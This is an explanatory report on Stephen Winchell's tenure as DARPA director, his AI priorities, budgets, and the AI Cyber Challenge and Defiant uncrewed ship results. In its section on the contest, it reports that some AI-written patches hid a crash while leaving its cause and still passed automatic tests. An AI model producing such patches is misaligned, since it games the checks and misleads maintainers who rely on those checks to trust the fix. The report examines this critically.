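# Stephen Winchell as DARPA director and his priorities for artificial intelligence

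## Winchell's career, his appointment and the powers of the DARPA director

Stephen Winchell is an American physicist and former submarine officer who has led the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) since May 2025. He is its 24th director. DARPA is part of the US defense department (the Pentagon, or in many official documents since September 2025, the Department of War) and pays outside teams to attempt high-risk military research. Before his appointment, Winchell held a series of jobs in military AI and autonomy (a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step). DARPA's website still listed him as director in early December 2026.

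### How the agency works

The US government set up DARPA in response to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The agency's stated mission is to "create and prevent technological surprise", and it takes credit for early work on stealth, precision weapons and the internet. Universities and companies do the research for DARPA programs, which normally aim only for proof of concept. Someone else, such as a military service or a manufacturer, then has to turn the result into something people can use.

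Program managers, who are DARPA employees on limited terms, design these programs. They pick a problem, decide what would count as solving it, and choose and oversee the teams. The route into the job can be informal. In DARPA's *Economics Aficionado*, an episode of the agency's podcast, David Rushing Dewhurst, who works on technology and economic strategy, said he pitched some ideas to a program manager, who introduced him to Phil Root, then head of the Strategic Technology Office. Root took him on in a supporting role, and about a year later, in April 2024, Dewhurst became a program manager himself. So a new line of DARPA research can begin below the director, when an office head takes a chance on someone.

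DARPA has six technical offices, each with its own head and portfolio. Four cover biological technologies, defense sciences, strategic technology and tactical technology. The fifth, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), is the main home of AI and cybersecurity research. It was called the Information Innovation Office (I2O) until DARPA (2026) announced the change in May 2026. The sixth, the Multi X Office, grew out of the old microelectronics office. Besides multi-year programs, the offices can run public challenges with prizes of up to $10 million or fund "seedlings", early projects meant to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

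### The budget and AI's share of it

At a conference in September 2025, Winchell said DARPA had more than 280 programs and a budget of nearly $5 billion a year, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* (2025). The enacted budget for fiscal 2026 was lower, at $4.322 billion. For fiscal 2027 the White House has asked Congress for $5.039 billion, about 17 percent more.

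How much of this goes to AI is harder to pin down. The best public breakdown is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which sorts federal computing research by subject. DARPA's main entries, in millions of dollars, are these:

| Subject | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
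| Cybersecurity and privacy | 185.4 | 261.9 | 195.6 |
| Electronics | 677.2 | 730.8 | 1,001.2 |
| All computing research | 1,270.1 | 1,363.0 | 1,469.6 |

On these figures, the 2026 request for AI equals less than 6 percent of the agency's enacted budget for that year, and DARPA planned to spend about four times as much on electronics. The AI row is almost certainly an undercount. It covers only research whose main subject is AI, and DARPA does not appear in the council's separate table for AI work inside other categories. DARPA also reported nothing under robotics and autonomous systems in any of the three years, although it was building an uncrewed ship.

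The fall of a quarter between 2025 and 2026 was not Winchell's doing, since the White House sent the 2026 request to Congress on May 2, 2025, before he had the job. The council says agencies tend to spend more on high-priority computing research than they first request, so the final figure for 2026 may well be higher.

### What a director decides

The director sets the agency's strategic direction and approves programs. For example, Dawn Zoldi (2026) reports in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*, her account of a speech Winchell gave to a geospatial intelligence conference in May 2026, that he had approved a new program three weeks earlier. The program is on how groups of AI agents reach consensus, and on security in advanced AI systems.

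To win approval, a proposal must answer four questions that an earlier director introduced: what the project is trying to do, in words free of jargon; how people do it today; what technical insight makes the new approach better; and what measurements would prove or disprove the idea. After approval, the leadership keeps asking whether the project is moving fast enough and whether it is risky enough in the right way.

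The director also stops programs, and Winchell says roughly 70 percent of them miss their targets. He has used the Liberty Lifter, a cargo seaplane, as an example of how stopping one should work. DARPA canceled it in June 2025, within weeks of his arrival, after officials concluded that the aircraft would cost too much to build for what it offered. Winchell said the team had run into the limits of physics and materials, and that its sensor and autonomy work could be used elsewhere. He would rather not make such decisions himself. "Ideally, people cancel their own programs," GovCIO Media quoted him as saying, and then return the money for a better use.

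Less is public about whom Winchell has appointed. John Paschkewitz became head of the Strategic Technology Office in June 2025, according to DARPA's *John S. Paschkewitz*, and Tyler McQuade, a chemist and former program manager, became deputy director in August. Both started under Winchell, but DARPA has not published who picked them, and Paschkewitz started early enough that he may have been chosen before Winchell arrived. It is also unclear who decided to reshape two technical offices in 2026. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) attributed the change to "the continuous alignment of investment strategy" and did not credit Winchell, though as director he was almost certainly involved.

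Winchell said in the same May speech that DARPA's portfolio of roughly $4 billion splits into three nearly equal parts. One goes to small businesses and companies new to defense work, one to universities, and one to the larger organizations that do systems engineering and classified development. He can push for one field over another within that total, but the White House makes the budget request and Congress decides what to grant. He has proposed more money for space, according to ISS Tracker's *DARPA chief says agency must harness commercial space boom*, though he would not give the amount.

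The director also has a less formal power, which is access to the top of the Pentagon. The military won't adopt a successful DARPA prototype unless a service writes a requirement for it and finds the money to buy it. In DARPA's *I2O Proposers Q&A* (2024), from five months before Winchell took over, staff of the AI office said that program managers had been pursuing this on their own, and that only one or two programs could expect to complete the process. The agency was trying a broader approach, in which the director would raise the matter with the deputy secretary of defense and work downward from there.

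### From submarines to Project Maven

Winchell grew up in Costa Rica, Venezuela and Colombia and is a native Spanish speaker. He graduated from the US Naval Academy in 2005 with a physics degree, according to his speaker biography, eMerge Americas' *Stephen Winchell*, and trained as a nuclear engineer. He served in the Pacific aboard USS Charlotte, a fast-attack submarine, then taught in the academy's department of electrical and computer engineering. He also earned master's degrees in applied physics and systems engineering, and an MBA.

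Winchell left active duty in 2012 for the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, a research center that does a great deal of military work. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Stephen Winchell*, a government biography from a few years later, describes his field tests, modeling and data analysis there, on subjects including sonar, unmanned vehicles and biometrics. His Presidential Innovation Fellowship took him to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies much as DARPA does for the military. He also worked for a venture-backed AI security start-up that his official biographies do not name.

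Winchell's job at Project Maven, formally the Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, probably matters most for his later views on AI. Maven was an early attempt to put machine learning to military use. It used video from aircraft, infrared pictures, and synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. The aim was software that could find and classify objects in these images using deep neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples.

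Winchell was Maven's chief engineer. By his own account, as Zoldi reports it, his team built the data pipelines that carried the imagery, the steps that prepared it for use, and "assurance capabilities", meaning ways to establish whether the software was reliable. This account is more modest and more informative than his speaker's biography, which says he guided some of the Pentagon's "earliest and most consequential" uses of machine learning. By this account, he worked on the engineering around the models, and none of his published biographies credits him with inventing a detection algorithm. They also don't say how well the software worked while he was there, so Maven is evidence of his experience but not of the quality of the results.

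From Maven he moved to the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new military uses for existing technology. There he ran the AI and autonomy portfolio, and his task was to get algorithms and autonomous systems into operational use faster. This work comes at the end of technology development, whereas DARPA's comes near the beginning. After years in that office, he might be expected to care a good deal about whether anyone adopts what DARPA develops.

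Throughout this time he also served in the Navy Reserve, deploying to East Africa for counterterrorism operations and supporting US Cyber Command and the Office of Naval Research. He was still a commander in the Reserve when he became director. He has since retired from the Reserve with a combined 20 years of service, according to his current official biography, DARPA's *Stephen Winchell*.

### The appointment

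DefenseScoop's *Trump administration picks new DARPA director* (2025) reported on May 8 that Stephen Winchell had been chosen and was expected to start on May 19. He took the oath on May 20, and DARPA (2025) announced it the same day. The American Institute of Physics profile *Stephen Winchell* lists him as a political appointee.

Stefanie Tompkins led DARPA under President Biden. Between the change of administration and Winchell's arrival, the acting director was Rob McHenry, who, like Winchell, is a former nuclear submarine officer. As a program manager from 2007 to 2012, McHenry worked on self-deploying unmanned ships, and that research led to the Sea Hunter vessel, according to DARPA's *Rob McHenry*. Winchell now promotes unmanned ships, which DARPA was studying well over a decade before he became director. By late June 2025, McHenry was appearing as deputy director again, at an event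 listed in the Mitchell Institute's *Aerospace Nation* (2025).

Winchell became director directly from the Strategic Capabilities Office and was never acting director. His official biographies and the Navy's career summary in DVIDS's *DARPA director addresses U.S. Naval War College, Naval Postgraduate School alumni* (2026) do not list any role in Project Overmatch, the Navy's effort to network its forces.

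### Under Emil Michael

Winchell reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael took office in the same month as Winchell. He inherited a list of 14 "critical technology areas", thought it was too long to set any priorities, and cut it to six. *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026) puts applied AI first. The others are biomanufacturing, supplying forces under attack, quantum technology (mostly sensors and clocks for when GPS fails), laser and microwave weapons, and hypersonic missiles. One senior official is responsible for each area and runs "sprints" that must produce something usable within months.

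Michael has also brought six organizations together under his own leadership: DARPA, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Office of Strategic Capital and the Test Resource Management Center. He already oversaw DARPA when Winchell took the oath, so this changed less for the agency than it might seem. But DARPA is now grouped with offices whose whole purpose is to buy or field technology quickly, and Michael has told Congress that his mandate is "battlefield-ready results".

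Winchell seems to have kept a fair amount of freedom as DARPA director, although the six areas formally govern where the Pentagon's research money and talent go. In May 2026, the month of Michael's testimony, he was promoting a new DARPA space strategy, even though space is not among the six. Neither is microelectronics, for which DARPA had requested about $1 billion. Michael told senators that both fields "remain important", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). Winchell also approved the program on AI agents that spring.

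Winchell and Michael also appear to have different roles in AI. When Michael described progress in applied AI to the House, nearly all of it concerned giving people access to commercial models. GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to large language models, had drawn 1.4 million users in five months. He did not mention DARPA when discussing applied AI, and his examples of its work were a contest for medical triage, another for heavy-lifting drones, and a program for off-road robotic vehicles. Almost by default, Winchell and his offices are left to research what commercial AI cannot yet do, or cannot do reliably, provided they can defend that research to a superior who measures progress in months.

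## What Winchell has said in public about AI, autonomy and risk

Winchell has talked about AI mostly in short remarks, often at events on other subjects. He made his most direct argument for it in August 2025, less than three months after becoming director.

### Old software and a ship without a crew

Winchell spoke at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where DARPA announced the winners of its AI Cyber Challenge. This two-year contest to build AI systems that find and patch security flaws in open-source software began before he became director. He told the audience that "ancient digital scaffolding" was holding everything up, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. He meant the old code and programming languages on which newer software rests. Over the years, this has built up "technical debt", the repair work that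 past shortcuts leave for later. Winchell called the problem "beyond human scale", so he wanted to automate the repairs.

Winchell's argument is that there is more faulty code than people can fix. In CyberScoop's account and in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), the podcast episode about the contest, he did not make the common argument that defenders need AI because attackers have it, or give figures for how slowly people repair code. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, told the same conference that patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care, against 60 to 90 days in most other industries. He explained that hospitals depend on specialized old devices and can't shut their systems down for an update. This somewhat weakens the case for automation, because an AI that writes patches faster would solve neither problem.

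Winchell recognized that a patch is useless until someone installs it. In the podcast he asked how DARPA could help small teams sell their systems and get them running on critical infrastructure. The agency had put up another $1.4 million for this and would pay each of the seven finalist teams up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000. He also named "American AI companies" among the strengths the contest drew on. CyberScoop reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models.

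That same month DARPA published a statement by Winchell about Defiant, its prototype ship, which has no crew or crew passageways. He said ships of this class would be cheap, durable and easy to manufacture, and would add to the Navy's "lethality, sensing, and logistics". GovCIO Media quoted him as telling the Global Aerospace Summit in Washington in September that "the real focus of it was not on the autonomy stack", meaning the software that lets the ship sail itself. DARPA mainly wanted a robot that smaller shipyards all over the country could build and maintain.

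Winchell used to run an AI and autonomy portfolio, but he said surprisingly little about AI itself in 2025. He valued both the code-repair project and the crewless ship project for their scale. AI could repair more code than people can, and a ship that needs no crew could be simple enough to build in large numbers.

### Three appearances in April 2026

Winchell gave several talks in spring 2026. On April 20, he addressed graduates of the Naval War College and the Naval Postgraduate School, where he had studied. He spoke of DARPA's commitment to "create technological surprise" and "dominate future battlefields", but the remarks DVIDS published contain nothing specific about AI.

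Winchell and Emil Michael had a joint session at eMerge Americas, a technology conference. The agenda, eMerge Americas' *Scaling AI for National Security* (2026), listed the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI faster and partnerships with frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. The organizers do not seem to have published a transcript, so the agenda shows only the planned topics.

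On April 29 Winchell told small businesses at DARPA's headquarters that the agency approves programs every week, and that "not a week goes by" without one that has its roots in a small business. DefenseScoop's *‘America’s seed fund’ is being revamped for modern warfare* (2026) reports that such firms had received $190 million the year before through two federal research programs, on top of their third of DARPA's core budget. Winchell described DARPA's role as "sucking out their best ideas, and then scaling them up". He added that every one of these ideas starts with innovators in small businesses, which was more a compliment to the audience than a description of the agency, since DARPA spends as much at universities.

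### Private companies in the lead

Winchell gave the fullest account of his thinking on May 3, 2026, at the GEOINT Symposium in Colorado, a conference on intelligence from maps and imagery. Most of the speech was about space. He said that putting a kilogram into low orbit cost $85,000 in 1980 and that SpaceX's Falcon Heavy cut this to about $1,400. He expects the next generation of rockets to cut it to between $100 and $400. By his figures, the United States launched 2,296 tons in the previous year and China launched 226.

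Winchell expects the American lead in space launch to grow and then shrink. The American share of everything launched, now about 90 percent, could pass 99 percent for a limited time, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). He wants the country to use that lead to build lasting industrial and military strength while it can.

He expects companies to do most of this. "Private industry is going to be in the driver's seat," Zoldi quotes him as saying, and the government will no longer dominate design and testing. According to a SpaceNews report of the speech, republished by ISS Tracker, he argued that companies now lead in launching rockets, building satellites and servicing them in orbit. He said DARPA can write flexible contracts and tolerate technical risk, so it should turn what these companies make into military prototypes. He also said DARPA is studying whether to capture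 an asteroid, stop it tumbling and hand it over to private industry to mine.

Winchell's view of AI is similar, although it comes from Zoldi's paraphrase and some of the wording may be hers. He recalled that DARPA bet $2 billion on AI in 2018 and launched 130 programs, and he credited these with laying the groundwork for the AI that is now changing business and defense. That seems to give DARPA too much credit, since Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017.

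Winchell says DARPA currently works on what commercial AI "cannot or will not do" and is not trying to compete with the frontier companies. It wants AI that runs a thousand times faster or uses a small fraction of the power. It also wants to verify models' behavior with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques that produce machine-checkable evidence that software does what it should and nothing else.

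The case for DARPA's involvement is stronger for verification than for speed and power. AI companies spend heavily on chips and electricity, so they already have a strong reason to cut those costs themselves. DARPA adds something only if it aims for a gain too large or too uncertain for a company to bet on, though a thousandfold gain would probably qualify. Proof that a model behaves as intended is harder to sell, and the military may need it more than most customers do. Winchell's paraphrased remark about work that companies "will not" do could refer either to research that doesn't pay or to military uses that companies refuse on principle.

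Winchell also mentioned an experiment inside DARPA in which a program manager works on a set of tasks using human judgment, while a team of experts tries to do the same tasks faster with AI. Zoldi's account includes no results. They would be useful because DARPA depends heavily on its program managers' judgment.

### The 70 percent figure

Winchell said at the aerospace summit in September 2025 that 70 percent of DARPA programs miss their targets. He presents such failure as a consequence of attempting hard things, and it may be. If the other 30 percent succeed, all programs cost the same and the failures are worth nothing, each success must be worth, on average, at least 3.3 times the cost of a program for DARPA to break even. A single success as valuable as the internet would make up for a great many failures.

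But an agency that chose its projects badly could also miss 70 percent of its targets, so the figure alone isn't evidence of ambition. It is also a loose measure of failure, because a program can miss its metrics and still produce something useful, or meet them all and produce a prototype that no military service ever buys.

A program's failure is respectable if it failed on the question it set out to answer and nobody could have answered that question for less money beforehand. Winchell's example, the Liberty Lifter seaplane, is hard to judge by this standard. He blamed the limits of physics and materials and said the team had failed "for the right reasons", but the officials who canceled the aircraft cited its cost. Both explanations can be true if the materials problem made the aircraft so expensive. But engineers may need years of design and testing to find a limit in materials, while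 they can often calculate before a program starts that an aircraft will cost too much. In the remarks that GovCIO Media reported, Winchell did not say which limit the team reached, or when. He also did not name a project that had taken over the team's sensor and autonomy work.

Winchell hopes people will cancel their own programs, but they have reasons not to. A program manager has only a few years at DARPA, and canceling a program can mean giving up the idea that brought them there. To address this, Winchell wants a culture of compassion and honesty, in which people can admit that something isn't working. He also wants each manager to run several programs, "so their eggs are not in one basket". The second approach is probably more dependable, because a manager with several programs loses less by canceling one.

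When Winchell talked about failure at GEOINT, he gave examples of persistence. DARPA took part in Corona, a secret spy satellite program of the late 1950s. Its satellites failed or flew empty 13 times before a flight in August 1960 photographed the Soviet Union. DARPA's researchers needed four attempts to develop an optical atomic clock that a company would take on. They have also worked for decades on a substitute for whole blood, and may now be close to one that medics could store without refrigeration.

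These stories are hard to reconcile with the Liberty Lifter. A manager who had learned to stop early might well have canceled Corona after its sixth flight. Winchell does not seem to have publicly offered a rule for when to persist and when to stop. He came closest when he said that each failure in the blood research exposed new science, but people learn something from most failures, so this reasoning could justify continuing almost any project.

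A better test would be for DARPA to record each program's estimated chance of success when the director approves it, and to compare the estimates with the results later. If managers typically gave their programs a 30 percent chance, then a 70 percent failure rate is a risk DARPA knowingly accepted. If they typically said 80 percent, the same failure rate means the agency has a problem choosing programs, however bold the projects were.

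### Research that fails and AI that does harm

All of this concerns the risk that research doesn't work. When it doesn't, DARPA bears most of the cost, and the program's budget limits the loss. When an AI system fails in use, it can harm patients, sailors or civilians who never agreed to the risk, and canceling the program afterwards does not undo the harm. It would therefore be reckless to accept as much failure in a deployed weapon or a hospital network as makes sense in a research portfolio.

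Successful research can also create this second kind of risk. The prizes Winchell described in the podcast reward teams for putting automatic repair into critical infrastructure, where a bad patch could do real damage. He did not discuss that possibility in the podcast. He has said that ships like Defiant will make the Navy more lethal, but he has apparently not said who would decide when such a ship fires.

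Winchell has come closest to discussing AI risk when talking about reliability. He described formal methods at GEOINT, approved a program on AI agents in spring 2026, and earlier worked on assurance at Project Maven, so he evidently regards reliability as a research problem worth funding. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, or about how much control people should keep over autonomous weapons.

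Winchell did not testify at two congressional hearings in May 2026 where lawmakers could naturally have asked him about AI and autonomy. The witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing on defense technology on May 14 were Michael and the heads of two of DARPA's sister organizations, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DVIDS's *DOW Leaders Testify to House on Tech, Innovation* (2026). On May 19, Michael testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Its chair, Joni Ernst, opened by saying she wanted to discuss frontier AI labs and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript.

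It was also Michael who spoke about misuse the following month. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reported that Michael found the weaponization of AI models concerning and thought the companies had a duty to guard against it. Winchell may agree with his superior, but Michael's words are not evidence that he does.

Winchell is not known to have commented publicly on any of these questions from June to early December 2026, though recordings or accounts of smaller events may include such remarks. The public record might look the same whether he is deeply worried about these dangers or hardly worried at all, because some of DARPA's work is classified and Michael usually speaks for the Pentagon on AI policy.

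## Test results from software repair by AI and a ship without a crew

Two of the programs Winchell has promoted, the AI Cyber Challenge and the No Manning Required Ship, have produced public test results. DARPA started both before he arrived. The contest opened in 2023, and its scored final began on June 26, 2025, five weeks after he took the oath, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. The ship was afloat by March 2025. The results therefore come from programs Winchell chose to continue and publicize, and they don't measure how well he picks new ones.

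### How software finds and repairs a flaw

Each team in the contest had to build a cyber reasoning system, which finds and repairs security flaws without human help. For *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven finalists and the organizers' records. Many of these researchers competed in the contest or helped to run it, so they know the systems first-hand but have a stake in the contest's reputation.

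All seven systems used fuzzing to find flaws, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. A program that accepts only valid spreadsheets, for example, rejects most randomly altered inputs, so six teams had a language model read the code and write scripts that generate suitable ones. Most teams also had models pick out suspicious code and write inputs to target it.

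The system then has to prove that the flaw is real by producing an input that makes the program crash or sets off a monitoring tool. This step is needed because a language model can describe a convincing flaw that doesn't exist.

A model reads the crash report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a patch. The system rebuilds the program with the patch, tries the crashing input again and normally runs the project's own tests to see whether anything else has broken. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Two teams also briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for other ways to trigger the same flaw.

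The organizers awarded up to six points for a patch and up to two for a proof, because a fix saves a developer more work. Teams also earned points for judging warnings from other security tools and for correctly matching patches to proofs. Late answers lost up to half their value, and teams that often submitted wrong answers lost additional points. The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models, and its system had almost no internet access apart from those models.

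The systems ran without human help. However, people planted the contest's flaws, and organizers checked the submitted patches by hand afterwards, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's repair software.

### What the teams achieved

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The table compares the combined results of the seven finalists with those of the nearly 40 systems in the semifinal. The final's results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA (2024) announced the semifinal results a year earlier, and the semifinal's percentages and patching time come from slides by the program manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

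| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to submit a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws also found | 1 | 18 |

Some accounts give lower percentages for the final, 77 percent found and 61 percent patched, because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws. It later corrected the total to 63. Its corrected page still says, wrongly, that teams patched 68 percent of the flaws they identified. They patched 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those they found.

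The improvement over one year is large, but the two rounds weren't the same test. The finalists had newer AI models and worked on a different set of projects. The organizers had also dropped a rule that a system had to prove a flaw itself to get credit for patching it.

Carney defines DARPA's figure of about $152 per task as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, whether a patch or an assessment of someone else's warning. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or more than $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. This second figure overstates the cost of a patch, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work and also found real flaws.

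But $152 is not a useful estimate of what a repair costs. If it is the total bill divided by the number of successes, there were about 2,360 successes. That exceeds the number that seven perfect teams could have earned on the planted flaws without duplicates. Zhang and colleagues report that one system broke down early and produced little except more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

### What planted flaws can show

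Because the organizers planted the flaws, they could count what every system missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software. They wrote most of the flaws specially, modeling them on past bugs, so a language model couldn't have memorized the answers.

The results are weaker evidence of how the systems would perform on code that nobody has prepared for them. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws when Zhang and colleagues tried it under ideal conditions. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, correctly patched 33 when they gave it a proof of each flaw. A few flaws were backdoors labeled with the word "flag", and a system only had to delete them. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems were also given the recent code change to search.

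Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying basic techniques reliably could have finished in the top three. Much of the ranking depended on which systems kept running. The second- and third-place teams both did worse partway through, probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Reliability matters to anyone who wants to run such a system, but its effect on the scores makes them a poor measure of how good each team's AI was.

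A later count by Zhang and colleagues raised the number of real flaws the teams found from 18 to 25. The teams patched 12 of these, or 48 percent, compared with 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. The sample is small, but it suggests that planted flaws are easier to fix. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

Automatic checks also let bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues reviewed Claude Code's work by hand and found that 20 of the 53 patches that had passed every automatic test were wrong. Some patches in their experiments hid the crash and left its cause in place. Another stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The two highest-ranked contest systems did better, but roughly 16 to 21 percent of their patches were wrong, which is still far too many for a hospital or a power company to install them without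 review.

### From the contest to late 2026

When DARPA announced the results, Winchell said that by releasing the systems as open source "we are immediately making these tools available for cyber defenders". Seven months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams. The teams had built them for a cloud environment that shut down after the final, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines.

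However, three teams had released stand-alone versions, and Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, said people could run its system on a laptop.

Chin and colleagues, some of them members of the winning team, then adapted the winning system to work without the old cloud. It found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them severe. Other finds after the contest included bugs in the Linux kernel and the printing software CUPS, according to OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 4* (2026), a podcast on open-source security. The techniques therefore work on real software, though most of what DARPA released wasn't ready for others to use.

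DARPA offered an extra $1.4 million to close this gap. Teams could collect it only by showing that they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The amount paid out would be a good measure of adoption, but DARPA does not appear to have published it.

Commercial AI has since found far more flaws than the systems in the contest did. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) reports that one run of the company's automated system validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

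Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) describes a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger for Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to the company's models. In early November, the ledger held 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws. Only 217 had a fix, and 4,866 were with the maintainers, the people who look after each project. In about two months, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries and 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software, so the true number of repairs is probably higher.

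Too few people are available to check what AI finds. By October, Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers can end up doing this work instead. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, Poireault writes. Of the 34 Stenberg had analyzed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities. In a pilot for six projects, GitHub and Microsoft did the sorting themselves and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

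This partly supports Winchell's case for automating repairs. But automating the search for flaws has lengthened the queue of work for people. The contest's designers anticipated some of this by rewarding patches more than proofs of a flaw and penalizing wrong answers. They were more lenient about duplicate proofs, which in practice take up maintainers' time. Anthropic's ledger contained 1,654 duplicates.

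A patch attached to every report would help only if maintainers could trust it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models from spring 2026 on six serious, real flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the software behaved. Both models had low success rates.

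### A ship that nobody can repair at sea

The No Manning Required Ship program set out to design a vessel with no provision for people. Its ship, USX-1 Defiant, is 180 feet long, weighs 240 metric tons, and has no beds, kitchen or life support. Greg Avicola, the program manager, said it is no wider than its largest piece of hardware requires. DARPA's *NOMARS* says the agency expects such a ship to be smaller, cheaper and more efficient in the water, and harder for an enemy to spot or tamper with. The simple hull also suits the smaller shipyards Winchell had in mind, which usually work on yachts, tugs and workboats.

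A ship without a crew has nobody aboard to replace a pump or restart an engine. Even if it navigates perfectly, it is useless if its machinery fails in mid-ocean, so the program emphasized reliability more than navigation software. The earlier Sea Hunter had also made navigation less novel.

DARPA's trial log, *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, records that Defiant reached the Pacific on September 4, 2025. It arrived at Port Hueneme, California, on September 8, having sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state in five days, an average of about nine knots. Over the following week it came close to 20 knots, and its autonomy system took it in and out of harbor and docked it several times. It also received water through a refueling line with nobody aboard. By the end of the month it had sailed another 1,000 miles and returned to Long Beach.

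Engineers then spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability. Defiant was back on the water in February 2026. By March 27, the date of the log's latest entry, it was in final acceptance trials for improved navigation and machinery-control software.

The refueling test matters because a ship that needs a crew to refuel can't stay out for long without one. DARPA designed Defiant to operate for up to a year without human intervention, but the longest passage in the log took five days. The log also doesn't include how many breakdowns occurred or how often people ashore had to step in. Defiant has crossed open water and docked by itself, but there is no public proof yet that it can spend months at sea without repairs, which is the central promise of the design.

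DARPA was still changing the ship in late 2026. In May, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA chose it as a candidate vessel for testing a new 800-kilowatt power system, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core* (2026). In November, the boat company Arc announced that it would supply electrical systems that can recover from faults automatically. Arc's press release, published by Seapower as *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), lists the ship's endurance as up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's figure.

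DARPA had planned to hand Defiant to the Navy's Unmanned Maritime Systems Program Office after the demonstration (DARPA, 2025). Sailors from a Navy squadron of unmanned ships took part in the trials, but neither DARPA nor the Navy appears to have announced a handover. Arc said in November that it would advise DARPA on the new system.

The Navy has meanwhile gone ahead with other ships. Congress provided $2.1 billion for medium-sized unmanned vessels in July 2025. In May 2026 the Navy chose seven companies' entries for sea tests, with follow-on production open to those that passed (U.S. Navy, 2026). Serco, which built Defiant, was not among the seven. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* that the Navy had ordered 30 medium-sized unmanned ships by the end of September. Some of them may use ideas from Defiant, but the Navy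 placed the order without waiting for DARPA to show that Defiant could last for months at sea.

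## What DARPA funds to make AI reliable and understandable

Winchell inherited both the contest and the ship, so the funding documents DARPA has published since he arrived are a better guide to what the agency now wants from AI. They also reflect other people's choices. The leaders of IPTO, the office for AI and cybersecurity, set much of the agenda, and the White House ordered the main new program on reliable AI.

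### IPTO's agenda

Patrick Lincoln heads IPTO, which went back to its 1960s name in May 2026. In DARPA's podcast episode *What's in a Name?* (2026), he said one reason for the change was to "reconsider the foundations of artificial intelligence". He and his deputy, J.F. Mergen, have organized the office's research into three areas: AI, built-in security and privacy, and what they call resilient megasystems.

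A system with built-in security protects data such as medical or travel records by design, rather than through tools added later. A megasystem may have a million complex parts. Lincoln's examples were a power grid and a swarm of a million drones. Interactions among the parts can cause unplanned effects, such as dangerous resonances in a grid, which the office wants to understand and then control.

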